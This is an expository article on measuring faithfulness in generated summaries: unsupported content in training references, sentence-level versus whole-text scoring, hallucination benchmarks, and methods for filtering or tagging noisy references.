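# Scoring the faithfulness of generated text by the sentence or by the whole reference

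## What faithfulness is and why training references contain unsupported content

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer source, which may be one document or several. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems write new ones and can add content that the source doesn't contain. Abstractive systems became popular in the mid-2010s with advances in neural networks. A summary is faithful when its source supports its content. Researchers can score faithfulness for each sentence or for the whole summary, and the two methods can lead to different training data and different conclusions about which system is better.

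Suppose a local newspaper prints this article:

> The Harbour Street library will close on Monday so that builders can repair its roof. The town council has set aside £40,000 for the work. Staff will lend books from a desk in the town hall until the library reopens.

An editor then writes a summary for the newspaper's website:

> The Harbour Street library shuts on Monday for roof repairs. The council is paying £40,000. Amos Reed, a shipbuilder, founded the library in 1911.

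The article supports the first two sentences of the summary but contains none of the information in the third. If researchers collect the article and the editor's summary as a training pair, the summary becomes a reference, which is the text that a model learns to imitate and that researchers later compare with the model's output. A summary written by the trained model is called a generated summary. Both references and generated summaries can contain unsupported sentences, which are sentences with at least some content that the source does not support.

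### Faithful and factual

The sentence about Amos Reed may well be true. It would then be factual, because it agrees with the world, but still unfaithful, because a reader with only the article could not confirm it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts it, but notes that other researchers had used "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which makes it a synonym for "faithfulness". A sentence can also be faithful but false, as the editor's second sentence would be if the newspaper had misprinted a cost of £400,000.

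Unsupported content is usually called hallucination. Ji and colleagues call it intrinsic when it contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year an Ebola vaccine was approved and the source gives 2019. They call it extrinsic when the source neither supports nor contradicts it, as in the case of Amos Reed.

Researchers disagree about whether a summariser may add true information that is not in the document. Maynez and colleagues thought it may if the additions are correct and improve the summary, but over 90% of the hallucinations from the best system they tested were wrong, which gives some reason for caution. It can also be unclear whether a sentence adds anything. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a golf article which reports that Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and a summary which says he won the Masters Tournament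 six times. Readers who follow golf will see a paraphrase, but others would have to look up the connection. The paper creates a separate class for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge, which does not include knowledge of the language. Across the models studied, an average of about 9% of summary sentences fell into this class. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, wrote plainly unfaithful sentences about 6% of the time, so a benchmark's rule on background knowledge can change a score as much as a strong model's real errors do.

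### Why references outrun their sources

People seldom write references to train models. Neural summarisers have typically needed many thousands of examples, so researchers gather texts written for other purposes and pair them by a rule. Ji and colleagues use the term "source-reference divergence" for mismatches between a source and its reference, which they attribute partly to such pairing rules and partly to tasks in which some divergence is unavoidable.

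XSum, a widely used dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, shows how a rule for choosing references can produce unsupported content. The reference is the article's introductory sentence, written by the journalist, and the source is the rest of the article. A journalist who gives a person's full name in the introduction need not repeat it below. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found only 79% of the named entities in XSum's training references anywhere in the paired source, against 96.5% for CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose references are story highlights. Maynez and colleagues showed 500 XSum references to three annotators each, and in 76.9% of them all three marked at least one word as unsupported. Most of the unsupported content was information added to what the article said. Only 7.4% of the references misused information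 that was in the article, and often this was because the journalist knew more than the article stated. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and, separately, the office of president without connecting them, and the journalist would write "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues assumed that the references were true and did not check them.

Similarly, a headline writer can draw on the whole article, but researchers turned English Gigaword, a large news collection, into a summarisation dataset by pairing each headline with only the article's first sentence. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) reports how three people judged 1,000 of these pairs. By majority vote, the first sentence fully supported 70.3% of the headlines, and the full article fully supported 92.8%. About three quarters of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came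 from text that the dataset's builders had left out. Results for a Japanese dataset were similar, with 61.4% for the first three sentences and 94.2% for the full article.

References in languages other than English and Japanese also contain unsupported content. *mFACE* (2022) used an automatic classifier to check the references in XLSum, a news dataset in 45 languages. It classified 69% of the Japanese references and 28% of the Punjabi ones as supported, and the share was above half in only three languages. Some of this variation may arise because the classifier works better in some languages than in others.

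In hospitals, the missing knowledge may never have been written down. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) paired the instructions that doctors write for patients going home with the Brief Hospital Course, a section of the discharge record that recounts the stay. Two medical students in their final stage of training marked 286 hallucinated spans in 100 of these doctor-written texts. Fifteen contradicted the source, and the rest were absent from it. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that such additions are usually not the doctor's mistake, because the doctor may know something that nobody documented, may have read it in another note, or may be recording a change made just before discharge. They also acknowledge that using only the Brief Hospital Course as the source inflates the count.

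Even with a wider source, references still contain unsupported content. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) used the Brief Hospital Course as the reference and all the notes from before discharge as the source. Only 60% of the medical entities in the references appeared in the source. Adams (2024) reports in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* that an average reference has about 50 entities, of which the notes contain 30.

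### How a model learns to add things

A summariser of the standard kind learns by predicting the reference one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it receives the source and the part of the reference that comes before, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss for one example is

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the source and yₜ is the t-th token of the reference. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that this sum shrinks, which means that the tokens of the reference become more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the source supports a token. "Amos" and "1911" count in the same way as "roof".

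The model cannot infer the name Amos Reed from the article. But from thousands of local stories whose references end with a line of history, it can learn that such a line tends to appear and often contains a person's name and an old date. Given a new article about a different library, it may then invent a founder. Matsumaru and colleagues found a small example of this in the output of UniLM, at the time the highest-scoring model on Gigaword. The source sentence reported a rise in home sales and mentioned a tax credit expiring "this fall". The generated headline placed the rise in November, but the article dated from August.

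Hegselmann and colleagues tested the effect of the references by training one copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 100 of the original doctor-written texts and another on the same 100 texts with the marked spans removed or replaced. On 20 new patients, the first copy produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary and the second 1.55, while the number of missing key facts barely changed. GPT-4 produced 0.70 hallucinations per summary with five original examples in its prompt and 0.40 with five cleaned ones, a difference they call marginal. With no examples, it produced 0.45.

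The test covered only twenty patients, and 1.55 is still well above zero. Flawed references are one cause among several. Maynez and colleagues found that neural systems trained on XSum misused material from the article in 17 to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the rate in the references, which suggests that the models themselves have weaknesses. Starting with a more capable model doesn't remove the problem either. Adams fine-tuned two newer open models, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 hospital admissions and found them highly prone to adding entities that the notes lacked.

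### Checking support automatically

Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators took 12 to 18 minutes to annotate each summary. At that speed, checking a dataset of 200,000 references by hand is impractical, so most work on faithfulness relies on automatic methods instead.

An entailment model, or NLI model (for natural language inference), takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source entails, so an entailment model can be used to check faithfulness. Matsumaru and colleagues took RoBERTa, a pretrained language model already trained on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, and trained it further on their own human judgements of headlines.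 It agreed with people on 91.7% of the held-out test pairs. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap between a generated summary and its reference. Entailment scores are easy to game, though, because a summary that copies the first sentence of the source will always pass. They also don't measure whether a summary covers the right things.

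Entity overlap is a cruder method that takes less computation. A program finds the named entities in a summary and looks for each in the source. Nan and colleagues define the score as N(h ∩ s) / N(h), where N(h) is the number of entities in the summary and N(h ∩ s) is the number with a match in the source. Part of a name is enough, so "Obama" in the source matches "Barack Obama". The library summary scores one half because "Harbour Street library" has a match and "Amos Reed" has none. Nan and colleagues' filter, which uses this check, would miss the year 1911 because they leave out dates and numbers as too hard to match reliably. The method also doesn't check how entities are related, so a summary stating that the Harbour Street library reopens on Monday would score perfectly. For medical text, Adams and colleagues matched terms through standard codes and similarity of wording, so that the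 abbreviation IUFD can match "stillbirth".

When a source is long, a checker must first find the passages relevant to each summary sentence. In the hospital data of Adams and colleagues, the average source has 703 sentences and the average reference has 23.5. Alignment matches each summary sentence to the few source sentences that bear on it. Their procedure picks the source sentence closest in meaning to the reference sentence, gives less weight to the words already covered, and repeats, up to five times. If a medical term is still uncovered but appears in the source, the procedure adds a source sentence that contains it. An entailment model or a human reader can then work with a page of evidence or less. However, a poor alignment can miss the evidence and make a supported sentence look unsupported.

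### Reference-level, summary-level, response-level

A faithfulness check can score a whole text or each sentence in it. Adams and colleagues plot hallucination rates, the share of entity mentions that the source lacks, both for each whole reference and for each sentence in it. The first is a reference-level score. A summary-level score covers a whole model-written summary, and a response-level score covers the whole of any model output, such as an answer to a question. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe response-level benchmarks as suited to comparing models and screening outputs, but point out that they don't show where an error is or how much of the text it affects. All of these terms refer to comparison with the source, not with a reference as in ROUGE.

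The rate of unsupported content depends on whether we count entities, sentences or whole texts. In the library summary, half of the entities and a third of the sentences lack support, and on a strict reading the whole text is unfaithful. References in XSum and headline datasets are only one sentence long, so scoring by the sentence is nearly the same as scoring by the whole reference, and results from those datasets provide little evidence about which level is better.

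The level of scoring matters when a team decides what to do with a training example like the one about the library. The team can discard the pair (filtering), which loses two good sentences along with the bad one. It can cut only the third sentence, as Nan and colleagues did when a longer reference named an entity missing from the source. It can also keep the text but take no learning signal from the bad part (masking), or rewrite the third sentence so that the article supports it (revision). A reference-level score is enough for discarding the pair, but for the other options the team has to know which part is unsupported.

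It also matters when the team grades a finished system. Suppose two systems each write ten summaries, each ten sentences long. The first puts one unsupported sentence in every summary, while the second writes nine fully supported summaries and one in which every sentence is unsupported. Scored by the sentence, the systems are equal, because each has ten unsupported sentences in a hundred. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) says that faithfulness benchmarks usually assume one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Under that strict rule, the first system fails on all ten summaries and the second fails on one.

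## Units of judgement and the rules that combine them

Every faithfulness score depends on the unit being judged, which may be the whole text or something smaller, and on the rule that combines the separate judgements into one number.

### What each unit can show

A reader can use a verdict on the whole text to decide whether to rely on the text as it stands, but not to locate its errors or judge their extent.

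A sentence is a convenient smaller unit because punctuation marks where it ends, so two people checking the same summary will usually count the same number of sentences. But a sentence may contain several facts. *Check grounding with RAG*, Google Cloud's documentation for a tool that checks answers against reference texts, gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search.) The founders are right but the date is wrong, and the tool treats the whole statement as unsupported. Other sentences contain no facts. Ding and colleagues put lines such as "would you like to learn more?" in a separate category. If a benchmark counts them as supported, a model can lower its rate of unsupported sentences by adding pleasantries.

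A claim is a single checkable statement, so a claim-level score can mark the founders as supported and the date as unsupported. But it can be hard to decide how many claims a sentence makes. "Amos Reed, a shipbuilder, founded the library in 1911" could be three claims (Reed built ships, he founded the library, the founding was in 1911) or two (a shipbuilder called Amos Reed founded the library, and this happened in 1911). If the rest of the library summary makes three claims, half of its claims lack support under the three-claim split and two fifths under the two-claim split. Belikova and Rykov point out that a claim-level score therefore reflects the quality of the splitting as well as the checking. Mapping the verdicts back onto sentences makes methods easier to compare but locates errors less precisely.

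A span is any stretch of text that an annotator marks, from a single character upwards. Spans can locate an error exactly, but people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the same model outputs. In 22.3% of the pairs, both people had marked the same number of spans, but one person's spans lay inside the other's.

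Entities are the easiest unit for a program to check, but they leave out what the sentence says about them.

A program can combine judgements on small units into a verdict on the whole text, but it can't recover the individual judgements from that verdict. However, judging small units separately misses errors that arise only between sentences, as when a pronoun seems to refer to the wrong person.

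### Combining the judgements

For a summary of n sentences, let uⱼ be 1 if sentence j is unsupported and 0 if supported. The table applies three common rules to a ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over sentences | (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − uⱼ) | 0.9 |
| Minimum | minⱼ (1 − uⱼ) | 0 |
| Any error fails | fail if Σⱼ uⱼ ≥ 1 | fail |

With yes-or-no judgements, the minimum and "any error fails" always agree. They differ when a checker gives each sentence a graded score. Suppose an entailment model gives nine sentences 0.95 and the tenth 0.30. The mean is 0.885 and the minimum is 0.30. "Any error fails" needs a threshold, and with a threshold of 0.5 the summary fails. The minimum depends on one sentence, so if the model scores that sentence wrongly, the score for the whole summary is wrong. Averaging, which the entailment-based metric SummaC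 uses, reduces the effect of the checker's mistakes and of real errors equally.

Scoring a system requires a further rule for combining its summaries. If there are N summaries, and summary i has nᵢ sentences of which bᵢ are unsupported, then

pooled rate = Σᵢ bᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

per-summary average = (1/N) Σᵢ (bᵢ / nᵢ)

failure rate = (number of summaries with bᵢ ≥ 1) / N

Suppose a system writes the ten-sentence summary above and a two-sentence summary with no errors. The pooled rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, the per-summary average is 5% and the failure rate is 50%. If the unsupported sentence were in the short summary instead, the average would rise to 25% and the other two figures would stay the same. Pooling weights each summary by its number of sentences, while the average weights all summaries equally.

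### The effect of length

The failure rate also depends on how long the summaries are. Suppose each sentence has the same probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others. Each sentence is then supported with probability 1 − p, and all n are supported with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one unsupported sentence) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of a model's sentences are unfaithful, errors are independent, and a single unfaithful sentence fails the whole summary. About 10% of five-sentence summaries would then fail, compared with 18% of ten-sentence summaries and 40% of 25-sentence summaries. To bring the failure rate for 25-sentence summaries down to 10%, the model would have to cut its sentence error rate to about 0.4%. A strict whole-text rule therefore favours systems that write briefly, even if their sentences are no more reliable.

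Real errors may not be independent, since a model can build on an early mistake. Ding and colleagues looked for this effect in 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. They estimated the probability that a sentence is faithful given the class of the sentence before it. The confidence intervals overlapped, except for the few sentences that followed one with no facts. They conclude that the dependence is weak, but the summaries averaged only five sentences, and overlapping intervals don't prove independence. If errors are roughly independent, and about 6% of GPT-5's sentences are unfaithful, as in that study, then about 27% of its five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

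### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose two systems each write 100 ten-sentence summaries. System A's unsupported sentences are all in ten summaries, five in each, while system B's are in 30 summaries, one in each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Summaries with at least one | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

B does better when scored by the sentence, but A does better when scored by the whole summary. If the errors had fallen independently at the same sentence-level rates, about 40 of A's summaries and 26 of B's would have failed, and B would have done better on both measures. A does better by the summary because its errors are concentrated in fewer summaries. In general, if every summary has n sentences and a share p of all sentences is unsupported, the failure rate can range from p, when the errors fill whole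 summaries, to np (capped at 100%), when they are spread as widely as possible. That range is 5% to 50% for A and 3% to 30% for B.

Which system is better depends on the use. A hospital that sends summaries to patients without review would probably prefer A, because 90 patients in 100 would receive a text with no errors, compared with 70 for B. An editor who corrects every summary before publication would have 50 sentences to fix with A and only 30 with B. B would also suit a search engine that shows single sentences from the summaries, because 3% of its sentences are unsupported, compared with 5% of A's. None of these counts reflects how serious an error is, so a wrong drug dose counts as much as a wrong weekday.

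### Scoring rules in current benchmarks

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies the "any error fails" rule. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as a question or a summarisation task. Language models judge the responses. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A system's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

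A model could do well under this rule by saying very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company had faced challenges, which the document would support. The judges therefore also check whether each response addresses the request, and a response that fails this check counts as inaccurate. In the original version, all three judges had to agree before a response was disqualified. Disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

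Jacovi and colleagues also tested how a judge should reach its verdict. They compared the verdicts from seven prompts with human labels on about 400 responses. Under one prompt, the judge gave a single verdict on the whole response, while under another it labelled each sentence separately. The table shows how often each approach passed a response that people had found ungrounded (not fully supported) and how often it rejected a grounded one.

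| Judge | Whole response: ungrounded passed | Whole response: grounded rejected | By sentence: ungrounded passed | By sentence: grounded rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 6.7% | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 4.1% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 1.2% | 32.3% | 17.2% |

Having the judge check each sentence before giving a verdict on the whole response caught far more of the ungrounded responses, but it also produced more false alarms, especially from Claude. The length formula offers a partial explanation for the false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of supported sentences will fail about 18% of fully supported ten-sentence responses if its mistakes are independent. The benchmark adopted the sentence-by-sentence prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o and a different prompt for Claude.

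*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the prompts and the strict rule but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The best score on the first version was 83.6%, from an older model, so the new judges are probably stricter. They are still far from reliable. On 320 test responses, of which people had accepted about 79%, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A judge that accepted every response would have matched it more often, but would have caught no errors.

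The software company Vectara scores each summary as a whole. Its detection model, HHEM, gives the summary a score from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Because each summary gets only one score, the effect of a single bad sentence depends on what HHEM has learned, and a long summary with a small error might still pass.

Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate. An August 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct with a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%. If refusals counted as failures, as unhelpful answers do in FACTS Grounding, the model would fail on about 11.5% of articles. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, which led the leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.6% and an answer rate of 99.8%, would fail on less than 1%.

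In late 2025 Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles in its hallucination leaderboard with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The lowest hallucination rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Vectara attributes the increase to newer, longer and harder articles, and reports that rates generally rise with article length. But the prompt allows a summary to be up to a fifth as long as its article, so longer articles may also produce longer summaries, which have more sentences that could be wrong. Vectara's announcement breaks the rates down by article length but not by summary length, so its figures don't separate the two effects. In May 2026 the leaderboard was using HHEM 2.3 with the larger dataset, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page.

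*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines human judgements of spans into a label for each summary. It uses 75 passages from Vectara's original leaderboard, each summarised by ten models. Annotators marked suspect spans as "benign" (unsupported but acceptable to a reader, for instance because they are common knowledge), "questionable" (open to dispute) or "unwanted". Each summary gets the worst label given to any of its spans, which the paper calls worst-pooling. This is the minimum rule applied to ordered categories instead of numbers.

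The ranking depends on which labels count as errors. If only unwanted spans count, GPT-4o has the lowest error rate, at 40.0% of summaries against 44.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If all three labels count, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest rate, at 61.3% against 66.7% for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh because many of its additions are benign. The rates are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages with summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so the rates don't apply to ordinary summaries. Vectara has since used human-annotated examples to guide a language-model judge called FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents as a more reliable basis for a leaderboard.

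### Why scores don't transfer between benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov argue that a hallucination detector has no score of its own, only a score on a particular benchmark. In slightly simplified notation, the score of detector d on benchmark B is

S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ) over the examples in B

Here x is the input, y is the model's output and E is the evidence for checking it. The detector's prediction is d(x, y, E), and ℓ is the benchmark's label. Π converts the prediction into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold or combining sentence verdicts into one, and μ is the metric that compares the result with the label. Changing the examples, the labelling rules, the unit, the conversion or the metric can change the score even if the detector stays the same, so two scores are directly comparable only if all of these are similar enough.

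Belikova and Rykov give an example of a single prediction that scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences. The choice of metric also affects the score, even when the unit is fixed. In a test on Mu-SHROOM, they treated one annotator's spans as the prediction and built the correct answer from the other annotators' spans. When they widened the correct answer from text marked by a majority to text marked by anyone, the score for exact matches fell from 0.288 to 0.071. The score on their own metric, which gives credit for a prediction that lies inside a marked span, rose from 0.410 to 0.750. They also demonstrate a weakness in their metric, which gives a perfect score for marking one character inside each error, even though this covers only 3.1% of the erroneous text on average.

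FaithBench shows that changing the unit can change which detector ranks first. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated texts and its accuracy on the rest, so that guessing scores 50%. RAGAS, a tool that splits a summary into claims and checks each one, did best on whole summaries with 62.3%, but on single sentences it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. A version of MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, did best on single sentences with 58.4%, up from 55.2% on whole summaries. Bao and colleagues conclude that RAGAS judges summaries well overall but may overlook individual statements. The way they obtained its sentence-level predictions may also have contributed, because they used its intermediate verdicts and counted any sentence it hadn't explicitly checked as judged supported.

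The same reasoning applies to scores for the models that write the summaries. For GPT-5, Ding and colleagues found about 6% of sentences unfaithful, Vectara reported more than 10% of summaries hallucinated, and 30.4% of responses failed in Cheng and colleagues' results. These figures don't contradict one another, but the length formula can't convert one into another, because the documents, tasks and judges differ as well as the units. The 30.4% also includes responses that failed to address the request.

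## The case for filtering whole references

Most methods for filtering whole references date from 2020 and 2021, when researchers were training summarisers on hundreds of thousands or even millions of automatically collected pairs. One argument for dropping whole pairs is that a dataset this large can lose many of them without much harm. Another is that each pair needs only one quick decision, with no need to align reference sentences with source sentences. The references that remain are also coherent texts, exactly as people wrote them. And where every reference is a single sentence, a sentence-level filter would drop the same pairs anyway.

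### Filtering by names

Nan and colleagues used a program to find the people, places, organisations, nationalities and events named in each reference, then searched the source for each one. In the library example, Amos Reed appears in the reference but not in the article, so a reference-level filter would drop the pair. The filter that Nan and colleagues built deletes only the sentence with the missing name, and drops the pair if the reference has no other sentence. It therefore works as a reference-level filter on XSum, where each reference is one sentence, but mostly trims references on CNN/DailyMail.

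Filtering kept 92.8% of the training pairs in Newsroom (a large collection of news articles with summaries), 99.9% in CNN/DailyMail and 66.4% in XSum. Adams and colleagues quote these figures in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* as the result of removing references, but the CNN/DailyMail figure counts every pair with at least one sentence left in its reference. The average reference there shrank from 3.90 sentences to 3.77.

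Nan and colleagues then fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on the original and the filtered data. On XSum, the share of entities in the generated summaries that also appeared in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. On CNN/DailyMail, the share rose from 99.4% to 99.9%. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) reports similar gains from filtered data, with the largest on XSum and on arXiv, a dataset of scientific papers. However, Nan and colleagues graded the summaries with the same name check they had used to filter the training data, and didn't ask people whether the summaries were more faithful.

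A name check rejects some faithful text and accepts some unfaithful text. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, asked three people to examine 290 entities in BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The annotators could infer 29% of the entities missing from the article, as a reader can infer "USA" from "New York". The summaries misused about 10% of the entities that did appear in the article. If human-written references are similar, a name filter would make both mistakes on them.

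### Filtering by entailment

An entailment filter can catch errors that involve no missing name. Matsumaru and colleagues used the classifier they had trained on human judgements to drop every headline pair in which the source did not entail the headline. This left 71% of the pairs in Gigaword (about 2.7 million) and 49% in the Japanese dataset (about 840,000). To restore the original number, they had a model write new headlines for the discarded articles and added these to the training data.

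On Gigaword, the classifier accepted 85.8% of the headlines from a model trained on all the data, 91.5% after filtering, and 93.6% after filtering and adding the new headlines. ROUGE-1 hardly changed (35.8, 35.2 and 35.9), but on the Japanese data it fell from 48.1 to 46.1 after filtering, and adding the new headlines did not restore it.

One person also judged 109 headlines from each model in each language. The share of truthful headlines rose from 77.1% to 85.3% in English and from 89.9% to 92.7% in Japanese, though the Japanese increase was only three headlines. This test compared the unfiltered model with the one that had both filtering and new headlines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Matsumaru and colleagues suggested that future work could remove only the unsupported part of a headline.

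### Skipping examples with high loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's training loss instead of a separate checker. They classified 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source sentence. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the rest, which makes sense because a model can't easily predict a fact that isn't in its input. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained such facts.

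Loss truncation uses this difference to filter during training. The model first trains on all the data as a warm-up, because early losses say little about quality and even a bad reference can teach fluent phrasing. The program then records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and finds the threshold q that separates the highest share c from the rest. From then on,

loss used in training = L if L < q, and 0 otherwise

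where L is the ordinary loss of the whole example. The program updates q after every 10,000 examples. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, so after the warm-up the model learned from only about 40% of the examples.

They justify the method with a bound on D, the total variation distance between the model's outputs and human references. D is 0 when nobody could tell the two apart and 1 when a perfect judge always could. The bound is

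D² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

where p_t is the distribution of the references that remain, p̂ is the model's distribution, and the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits those references. Without truncation, a single reference that the model considers impossible makes the divergence infinite. But D cannot exceed 1, and with c = 0.6 the last two terms already add up to 1.56. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the setting used for Gigaword, and can be informative only when c is below about 0.41.

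Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search (a standard way of finding a likely output) and 3.63 for the human references. Kang and Hashimoto also gave the truncated model an advantage by generating many headlines with it and picking one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss, so the ratings don't show how much truncation contributed by itself.

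The method works only if unsupported references have higher losses than supported ones. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested this on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and three text simplification datasets: Cochrane (medical reviews with plain-language summaries), MedEasi (medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences). After one pass through XSum, references with an unsupported entity had an average loss of 0.049, against 0.043 for the others. The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them cleanly. Most tokens in a reference aren't part of an entity, and their losses obscure differences in the losses of the few that are.

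Flores and Cohan's repair detects bad references in a finer-grained way, by adding up the loss on entity tokens only, but it still skips the whole reference if that sum is too high. The table gives the share of generated texts with at least one entity missing from the source.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
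| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

The repair helped on two datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary truncation on three. On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so loss gave the repair no useful signal. On Cochrane the repair helped, but ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8. Each result comes from a single run. The rates also depend heavily on how the program matches entities, so comparisons within the table are safer than the absolute figures. Akani and colleagues, who allowed for variant forms of a name, found a missing entity in only 3.9% of BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries.

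### Labelling quality instead of dropping pairs

A softer alternative keeps every pair but tells the model how noisy each one is. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Fillippova, 2020) applies this approach to WikiBio, which pairs a table of facts about a person with a reference from that person's Wikipedia biography. About 62% of the references contain information that the table lacks. Fillippova scored each pair for noise, divided the pairs into five groups by score, and put a tag for the group (a control code) at the start of the input. After training, the model always received the tag for the cleanest group.

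One version of the score is the share of words in the reference that don't appear in the table. The other compares two models, one that is given the table and one that is given only the text so far. If the table lists a profession but no nationality, the first model assigns a high probability to "writer" after "is a" and a low one to "French". The second model isn't given the profession, so it may assign "French" a higher probability than the first does. The score is the share of tokens that the first model predicts wrongly and that have a higher probability under the second.

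People judged 51% of the sentences from an ordinary model faithful, compared with 76% using the word-based tags and 66% using the model-based tags. The model-based tags did not reduce the number of table entries a sentence covered (4.5 on average), and the word-based tags reduced it only slightly, to 4.3. Training on only the cleanest 20% of pairs did much worse on automatic measures, though a filter that drops 80% of the data is unusually severe. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, fell from 41.0 to 31.9, and precision against the table barely improved.

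Later work applied the same idea to smaller units, as in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021).

### Filtering and control codes in 45 languages

Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, the published version of *mFACE*, compared filtering with control codes on XLSum. Their entailment model accepted only 41% of the references in an average language, and rejected 70% or more in Gujarati, Marathi and Punjabi. It accepted over half in seven of the 45 languages. (The paper's text says three, but its table lists seven.)

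They fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters, on all the pairs, on the accepted pairs only, and on all the pairs with a tag marking each as entailed or not. As a control, they trained it on a random subset with as many pairs in each language as the filter had kept. For each of the first three models, they evaluated two checkpoints (copies saved during training), one with the best ROUGE score and one with the best entailment score. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per language from each of these checkpoints.

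| Training data | Best-ROUGE checkpoint: entailed | Best-ROUGE checkpoint: fully supported, according to people | Best-entailment checkpoint: entailed | Best-entailment checkpoint: fully supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64% | 44% | 68% | 47% |
| Accepted pairs only | 72% | 46% | 76% | 52% |
| All pairs, with tags | 72% | 49% | 71% | 47% |
| Random subset | 70% | – | – | – |

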